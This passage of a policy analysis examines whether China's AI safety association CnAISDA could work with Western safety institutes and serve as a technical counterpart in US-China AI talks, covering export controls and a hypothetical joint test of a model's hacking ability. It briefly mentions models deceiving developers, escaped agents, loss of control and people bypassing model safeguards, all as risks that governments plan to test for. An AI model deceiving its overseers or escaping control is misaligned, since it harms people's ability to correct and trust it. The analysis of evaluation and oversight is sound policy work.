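Xue Lan's role in the Singapore Consensus shows how foreigners can work with the association's leaders without involving the association. He sat on the drafting committee with Zhang Yaqin, another Tsinghua scholar, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025).

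### The International Network

China had not joined the International Network of safety institutes by the time the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, and we found no sign that the members had invited it. The Network had confirmed its new name, which leaves out "safety", at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced these changes, listed only the ten founding members. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after the Seoul meeting, listed the same ten.

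It is less certain that the Network was deliberately keeping China out. The Chinese delegation in Paris suspected this, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. But the Network had admitted no new members in its first 20 months. India was still not a member, even though it had announced its own institute in January 2025 and the Network planned to meet at the Indian summit a year later. A policy against China and a general lack of interest in new members would look the same from outside. We also don't know whether China has asked to join.

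The network's new name weakens CnAISDA's case for joining as China's equivalent of a safety institute. Members now describe their common work as measurement and evaluation, and Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT could contribute more to that than CnAISDA could.

The members' technical views should cause little trouble in Beijing. In San Diego they agreed that testers should state the purpose of a test, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They also wanted tests to cover different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists these points. At the Shanghai workshop, Andrew Yao similarly called for open methods and reproducible evaluations.

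In Seoul the Network presented its first guide to good practice, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. The guide is public and meant for independent testers, so a Chinese laboratory can follow it without belonging to the Network. But outsiders have no say in the text and no chance to hear about unpublished tests that went wrong.

American influence over the Network has probably declined. The United States was its first chair and promised it $11 million, but, as Singer and colleagues point out, $3.8 million of that was to pass through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration has largely dismantled. Britain, the new coordinator, controversially invited China to Bletchley Park in 2023. Britain's new role does not make an invitation to the Network likely, because the United States is still a member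 and British policy has also changed since Bletchley.

### Britain

UK AISI had approached Chinese organisations before anyone in the West had studied CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues mentioned these approaches in June 2025, but their main text gives no details. Zeng Yi's Beijing institute had hosted a meeting for UK AISI, but it did not join CnAISDA, so the association did not inherit that contact. We found no report of a meeting between CnAISDA and UK AISI, although we searched only in English.

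The case for British contact with China predates the association. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, addressed the foreign secretary, David Lammy, who was about to visit Beijing. He argued that Britain and China shared an interest despite their rivalry, because no country wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon with a model's help or a model to deceive its developers.

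Singer recommended three proposals from a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists. Governments would agree on how to convene their safety authorities in an emergency, create a framework to stop work on models that reached certain levels of risk, and fund independent research into ways of checking developers' safety tests. He thought none of this was likely to improve China's offensive capabilities. He considered exchanges of technical knowledge riskier and wanted Britain to examine each one first.

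Seven months later the two governments held their first dialogue on AI. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side, which included officials from the NDRC, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration. A director from the British Foreign Office led the British side, which included officials from several departments, among them DSIT, UK AISI's parent ministry. Concordia AI's account does not list CnAISDA or UK AISI among the participants.

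Three months after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, Britain held talks on AI with Chinese ministries, without CnAISDA. Governments normally send officials to such talks, so its absence was not a snub, but it does show the limits of CnAISDA's claim to represent China. Its members may still have advised the Chinese side, since two of them, CAICT and CCID, work for the industry ministry.

According to China's brief summary of the meeting, both sides supported the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI, help for developing countries through a United Nations agreement, and further exchanges and practical cooperation. Britain had not published its own summary when Concordia AI wrote about the talks. Concordia AI thought the dangers of frontier models might have come up, given Britain's interest in them, but could not confirm it. A few days earlier, China's ambassador in London had called for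 testing for AI risks and complained that "some in the UK" were stretching the idea of national security too far.

By 2026 British ministers were looking elsewhere for partners. On 28 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She said that many countries had become interested in UK AISI's work after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model that month, and that working with them should not weaken Britain's relationship with Washington.

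Kendall's policy does not forbid contact with China, but it treats China as a power to balance rather than one with which Britain will share what it has learned. UK AISI also has a practical reason for caution. Developers give it unreleased models voluntarily, and a company could stop if it feared that the results might reach a Chinese laboratory. We have seen no evidence that any company has threatened to stop, but the institute would still be risking access that CnAISDA cannot replace.

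Geopolitechs reported that after JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, some Chinese participants speculated that the quarrel might lead to cooperation between China and the European Union. Most doubted it because of deep differences in ideology and policy.

### Singapore's work with BAAI

Singapore is not a Western country, but its institute belongs to the Network and has red-teamed AI jointly with BAAI, a CnAISDA member. No Western institute is known to have done joint testing with a member. Singer and colleagues mention the red-teaming in a single sentence, as a sign that CnAISDA might find partners outside the United States. They expect that whoever works with the association will help shape its agenda.

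The example shows that a government can belong to the Network and also test models with a Chinese laboratory. Singapore remained a member afterwards, and its institute wrote part of the material that accompanied the Network's 2026 guide. But the exercise involved BAAI, not the association. It may also have taken place before the United States put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, in which case it is weak evidence of what Singapore would be willing to do now.

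### The United States

In mid-2026 the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concluded that American officials, including those at CAISI, had "not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community". It said the same of the international summits that both countries had attended since Bletchley, so the criticism applies to the Biden administration as well as Trump's.

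American and Chinese officials did meet in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but diplomats and national security staff ran the American side, and the channel did not continue under the next president. Asia Society blames this mainly on the lack of institutions with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. It cites no specific evidence for its judgement about the safety community, and it might not know of private conversations. But the judgement matches what Singer and colleagues had expected a year earlier, when they saw "minimal U.S. appetite for engagement with CnAISDA".

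CAISI is in an awkward position. Part of its work is to assess Chinese companies' models, and Asia Society describes the American assessments as sometimes politicised, so a Chinese researcher may see CAISI as an opponent. Its leaders also have reason to avoid political risks. In April 2026, according to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. A meeting with a Chinese network that includes a blacklisted laboratory would be much harder to defend in Washington than a former job at an American company.

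Both sides can study each other's public models without meeting or asking permission, as CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab have done. But without contact, they lose the chance to ask each other why two tests of the same model gave different results.

### What the Entity List forbids

BAAI's place on the US Entity List is the clearest legal obstacle to joint work. The Commerce Department added 80 organisations from several countries to the list on 25 March 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the official notice that covers BAAI, the bureau accused BAAI and a Beijing technology company of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation. It also said they had developed large AI models and advanced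 chips for defence purposes.

Asia Society wrongly attributes the listing to the Biden administration. Trump had been president for two months by then, so reversing it would mean his officials undoing their own decision.

BAAI protested at once, saying it was "shocked" that the United States had listed "a private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that BAAI also said its research was open to the public and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety. This does not refute the charge, because an army can use a published model and a laboratory can talk to foreigners about safety while it does defence work. But the bureau published no evidence with its accusation,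 so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

American officials by default refuse licences to send BAAI items covered by US export rules. The licence requirement also covers re-exports and some goods made outside the United States, so a British or Singaporean institute could need an American licence to pass certain equipment or software to BAAI.

According to AI Frontiers, the list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and a listing is "sure to have a chilling effect". An American researcher could probably discuss a published paper with someone from BAAI, but might not be allowed to share unpublished testing software. Many researchers would rather cancel a meeting than ask a lawyer what is allowed.

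The notice does not name CnAISDA or any of its seven other members. A foreign institute can share something with Shanghai AI Lab without sending it to BAAI, but anything it sends to the association for all its members also goes to BAAI. The listing therefore gives foreigners a reason to deal with the members individually, although CnAISDA's main attraction was supposed to be a single point of contact. The listing also affects a member that had helped bring Chinese and foreign scientists together.

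A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes with the Treasury, adds organisations to the list by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote, so the Defense Department alone could keep BAAI on it. Commerce chairs the committee and CAISI is part of Commerce, so CAISI would have to explain to its own department why it wanted to work with an organisation that the department had helped to blacklist.

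Removal from American lists was nonetheless the request Graylin and colleagues heard most often at the 2026 Shanghai conference. Chinese contacts described it as an easy way for Washington to show good faith. Graylin favours a conditional trial with a few non-sensitive firms because the United States could reverse it. Critics reply that removal gives a Chinese organisation real capabilities in exchange for goodwill. Graylin names Alibaba and Tencent as companies lobbying against designations but does not mention BAAI, which would be a poor choice for the trial because it has been accused of building models for defence.

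Congress could add further limits. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues pointed to proposed legislation that would restrict AI research with China. A university or agency planning a project of several years has to consider whether such legislation could make the project illegal before it ends.

### Could joint testing make models more dangerous?

A hacking test illustrates the American fear that technical cooperation could improve China's military abilities. To learn whether a model can break into a server, a tester has to get the best possible performance out of it, or the result will understate the danger. So the tester refines the instructions, gives the model better tools and lets it try again. Anyone who receives a full description of these methods learns both how to measure the model and how to make it a better attacker.

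The test materials can also be dangerous. A set of questions about biological weapons, with correct answers, could help someone build one. Canada's safety institute has argued in a paper for the Network that testers should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold such material, along with the techniques they use to bypass a model's safeguards. Even allies have not fully settled what testers should share, a question the Network's members left open in San Diego.

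American policy has since become more secretive. A June 2026 executive order provides for a classified test of advanced models' cyber abilities, partly because publishing a threshold could reveal American offensive and defensive capabilities. American officials will struggle to agree on a shared danger threshold with Chinese testers if they are not allowed to disclose their own.

According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a system properly without access to it, but in Washington this can sound like a demand for sensitive American technology. The researchers are right that testers need access, since UK AISI and CAISI also seek special access to the models they test. But a developer that gives its own government access to an unreleased model has no similar reason to give it to a rival government.

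These objections apply more to some joint work than to others. Two institutes could run the same public test on the same open model and compare scores without revealing a weapon recipe or an unreleased product. Both sides already have access to the software, since Shanghai AI Lab has used UK AISI's free program Inspect. British and Chinese testers could learn whether they get the same results from the same test. They would learn much less about biological weapons or deception, the dangers on which Singer thought Britain and China had most reason to cooperate.

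## Could it be the technical counterpart in the US-China AI dialogue?

CnAISDA probably couldn't fill that role alone, since it has no authority to negotiate and no laboratory of its own, but it connects several of the people American officials would need for a technical discussion. The two governments had no regular talks on AI, so this was of little practical interest until mid-May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing to open a government dialogue on the subject.

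### The talks of 2026

Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society analysed the plan that summer. The first exchange took place on 20 September, during trade talks in New York, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered it in one sentence. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American one. They also led the AI discussion, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also reported. None of these reports names another Chinese participant.

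The trade talks give the AI dialogue a working channel with access to both leaders. They also expose it to disputes over tariffs and chips, and leave economic officials in charge of a subject few of them know well.

On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further exchange of views. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's November deadline for the exchange. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the official texts, which differ slightly. The Americans promised the exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The White House also used the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "AI".

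On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Diplomats and trade officials can't do much on that subject by themselves, so a technical counterpart would matter most there.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which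 reported that Xi spoke more generally about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. The leaders could promise either of these things without asking anyone to test a model.

The leaders' meeting was apparently separate from the promised exchange. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November and had been discussing its agenda and participants. The dialogue may well have taken place, but we found no report of it, and we did not check the Commerce Ministry's later briefings or the news from December. We don't know who was on the Chinese side, or whether it included anyone from CnAISDA.

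### What happened in Geneva

The two governments had held an AI dialogue once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Sheehan, the foreign ministry's department for North American and Oceanian affairs led the Chinese delegation, which also included the science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the Cyberspace Administration and the Party's foreign affairs commission. As far as he knows, the American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. A senior director at the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led it.

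The Chinese delegation therefore included most of the agencies that make AI policy, but neither list includes a body whose main work is testing models. The US AI Safety Institute was then part of the Commerce Department, though Sheehan does not say whether the department sent anyone from the institute. Asia Society found technical expertise "sorely lacking" at the meeting.

That November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It blamed the end of the Geneva channel under Trump mainly on the channel's generalist staff.

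One failed dialogue can't prove this, because a new administration that distrusted its predecessor's diplomacy might have ended a technical channel too. The American institute's later history does give the argument some support. It was renamed and lost much of its freedom to publish, but it kept testing models under Trump, while the State Department envoy's position disappeared. A channel between two testing bodies might have been more likely to survive than one between two envoys.

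### Expertise without authority

Asia Society says both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can evaluate advanced models have little power over them, and those with power can't evaluate them. It still considers mistrust between the two countries fundamental, but sees this gap as a further obstacle. It argues that even when the leaders want to cooperate, their officials may be unable to reach an agreement that anyone can carry out.

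In the United States, CAISI has the most expertise in government at testing frontier models, but it cannot license or block one. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Other officials in CAISI's department have used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, over fears that adversaries would get around its safeguards. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cyber defence, has more influence than CAISI and wants a major role in testing. The White House's cyber office wants to lead. Trump listens to Bessent, but Bessent has only a small staff, and his department has little experience with AI.

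Bessent's relations with the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, have not made this easier. In November he publicly criticised the department for leaving a company off a trade blacklist, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote a new chip rule that the Commerce Department issued. If Bessent wants CAISI's testers to join the talks with China, he needs the Commerce Department to lend them.

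China's agencies have a similar problem. The foreign ministry can speak about principles, but Asia Society says it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage AI. The NDRC influences AI policy but concentrates on industry and data centres. The Cyberspace Administration can require security assessments before a chatbot reaches the public, but it does not specialise in frontier risks. The laboratories and think tanks in CnAISDA know more about those risks but have no power to act on their findings.

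The United States would send an agency, CAISI, while China would send CnAISDA, a network of eight institutions that answer to different superiors. Someone from CAISI can commit the agency to run a test by a certain date, but a CnAISDA representative would have to consult the eight institutions first. Asia Society thinks this mismatch could complicate the choice of formal technical counterparts. It also notes that CnAISDA seems to be on good terms with China's leading AI companies, but has found no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as CAISI's do.

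Asia Society hopes the dialogue will force China to concentrate testing in "a smaller and empowered subset" of CnAISDA's members. There is a partial precedent if Sheehan is right that foreign demand helped create the association. But the government avoided choosing among existing bodies then, and Asia Society now wants it to choose. An American request might help one of the members get chosen, but it would not give that member the legal powers it would need.

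In the meantime, Asia Society advises the United States to map the network and engage it deliberately instead of talking only to official bodies. It says the association's leading figures are the most likely source of the expertise and trust that a government channel will need. Several, including Andrew Yao, have worked with Western scientists for years. Asia Society also suggests watching whether Zeng Yi is in the Chinese delegation, as a sign of how Beijing will approach the dialogue.

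This seems sensible and does not require CnAISDA to become an agency. The foreign ministry already relies on outside experts, including those at Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, where Fu Ying is honorary dean. They could advise or join a Chinese delegation without the association having any formal role. However, He Lifeng's trade team runs the dialogue, and we don't know how much it consults the foreign ministry's advisers.

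### Sheehan would talk to the regulator

Sheehan's guide, published soon after the Beijing summit, starts from what the Americans want to discuss and asks who in China could answer them.

| Subject | Sheehan's preferred counterpart | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political leadership of the talks | He Lifeng | Bessent's usual counterpart and a former head of the NDRC |
| AI policy in general | NDRC, which could also lead the delegation | Coordinates AI policy among the ministries |
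| Compulsory tests and standards for frontier models | Cyberspace Administration, with TC260 and CNCERT | Writes and enforces most of China's binding AI rules |
| Where the science is heading | Science ministry | Advises the leadership on science and technology |
| Applications and industry standards | Industry ministry | Oversees CAICT and other technical bodies |
| International governance | Foreign ministry | Leads China's AI diplomacy |

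CNCERT coordinates China's response to cybersecurity emergencies. Sheehan discusses CnAISDA only briefly, under the NDRC and in a footnote, rather than as a separate subject. In the footnote, he writes that it is unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members. He treats Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT, Yao and Xue as significant in their own right.

Sheehan was right about He Lifeng, who led the first exchange four months later. Sheehan considers He's ties to the NDRC especially strong because He used to run it and a protégé runs it now. If the association is under the NDRC, as Sheehan was told, He would have easy access to the association's experts. This is our inference, and no source reports that he has used that access.

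For testing, Sheehan chose the Cyberspace Administration because it has rules and can enforce them. It already runs mandatory registration and testing of AI models before release, the subject Bessent raised in November. It also serves a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. TC260, a body under the Administration, has a new working group on AI safety and is turning the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework into technical standards.

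The regulator, however, mainly focuses on domestic matters and has spent most of its effort on political content. As far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience of discussing technical questions with foreign officials. He would have it lead a working group rather than the whole delegation. More generally, he finds that the Chinese best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while those with power often have little experience of such talks or interest in them. CnAISDA is an extreme example of the first group.

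Elmgren and Guest had advised against working with this regulator, partly because they were looking for researchers with whom a safety institute could share work. An institute can do that without involving a censor, but a government that wants to know what Chinese developers must do before releasing a model can hardly avoid the agency that decides. The objection to working with a censor still applies to the content of any joint work, since the same officials test models for political loyalty.

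Asia Society would thus give power to the people who test, while Sheehan would talk to those who already have it and rely on them to learn more about testing. Sheehan's route looks easier, because a regulator can commission tests from Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT without a new law or a contest among ministries. CnAISDA would be left with the useful but minor job of helping the regulator find experts. Sheehan calls parts of his guide informed speculation and points out that China will choose its own delegation.

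Neither government is likely to promise much at first. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sheehan expects each country's own rules to matter more than agreements between the two, and thinks talks are valuable for warnings about new risks and for shared testing methods.

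### Who would answer the incident channel?

The governments have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but the announced texts don't define one. Stephen Wu, founder of an investment fund, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a hack that uses AI or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted in The Straits Times, described a scenario in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would then convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

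CnAISDA would be a poor choice of technical counterpart. The counterpart must be available at night, find out quickly what happened inside a Chinese company, and speak for the state. An association without staff can do none of these things. CNCERT seems a more natural choice for the technical role, with a senior official beside it to give political assurances. We found no announcement of who will do the job.

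The association could help earlier, when the two sides define which incidents to report. American officials would probably rank loss of control above misinformation, whereas TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies omit loss of control. If each side used its own list, the Chinese might report a false rumour but not an escaped agent. Yao and his colleagues are well placed to explain to Chinese officials why loss of control belongs on the list.

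### A shared test of hacking ability

To illustrate the division of labour, suppose both governments want to know whether an AI model could help someone break into a company's computers. They choose a model that anyone can download, so neither has to reveal a secret. Each side builds the same imitation company network, with invented data and known weaknesses. Each gives the model the same instructions and tools, then records how far it gets and how often it succeeds.

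The table shows who could supply what. The pairings are our own, based on the bodies' existing work and powers.

| What the test needs | United States | China | What CnAISDA could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and people to run them | CAISI | Shanghai AI Lab, perhaps with CAICT | Get its members to agree on one set of tasks |
| Knowledge of real attacks | NSA | CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security | Very little |
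| A threshold for danger | Security agencies, with CAISI | Cyberspace Administration, advised by TC260 | Offer expert advice |
| Unreleased models, for a later test | Voluntary agreements with companies | Cyberspace Administration, through its registration rules | Introduce testers to companies |
| Power to act on the result | No agency with clear authority | Cyberspace Administration | Nothing |

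The association would be most useful at the beginning, when the two teams have to agree on many small matters, such as how long the model may work, whether a tester may give it a hint, and how many attempts to run. If the Americans saw the model succeed in 9 of 20 attempts and the Chinese in 4 of 20, the gap between 45% and 20% could well be luck. With 200 attempts each, the same percentages would almost certainly mean that the teams had run the test differently. CnAISDA could bring the Chinese specialists together to settle such questions before they meet the Americans, which would spare CAISI separate negotiations with each institution.

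The association could not safely receive unpublished software on its members' behalf. Because BAAI is on the Entity List, CAISI would have to send any such software directly to Shanghai AI Lab and make sure it went no further. The Chinese team would also have to name the model in its results, which CAICT has usually avoided in its published tests.

Another difficulty is that intelligence agencies might see the work. According to Sheehan, the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. American officials would worry that a better method of testing attacks would reach Chinese hackers. Chinese officials have the same reason to worry about the NSA, which both attacks and defends networks. Using civilian testers on each side could make the exchange look less threatening, but CnAISDA cannot guarantee what the security services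 would do with the results. Asia Society also found no sign that China's technical bodies have the links with security agencies needed for classified testing.

Then the two sides would have to decide what the score means. Shanghai AI Lab has published its warning thresholds, but the American test for dangerous cyber abilities is to be classified. The two teams could agree that a model succeeds 45% of the time, and the Americans could still refuse to say whether they consider that dangerous.

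Politics could spoil even a successful test. In November Bessent described Chinese models as "dangerous", said that people were using them in cyberattacks, and called an American lead the best defence. A Chinese laboratory might reasonably fear that he would use a Chinese model's bad score to argue for tighter chip controls. The two sides would need to agree on publication before running any tests. They might also begin with one American and one Chinese model, so that neither country's models were tested alone.

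Asia Society recommends cybersecurity as an early subject because both sides recognise the risk, but calls it particularly sensitive because of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure. It thinks biological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss, since neither government wants terrorists or other states to acquire biological or nuclear weapons. The US Energy Department has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. CnAISDA would have less to offer on nuclear risks, because we found no published tests of AI models for those risks by any of its members.

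If the shared test did find a danger, the governments would face the question of what developers must do before they release a system. Abiri (2026) wanted the dialogue to turn to this question next, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November. CnAISDA's experts could advise on the answer, but the Cyberspace Administration would have to enforce any requirements in China, and no American agency clearly has the power to do the same.
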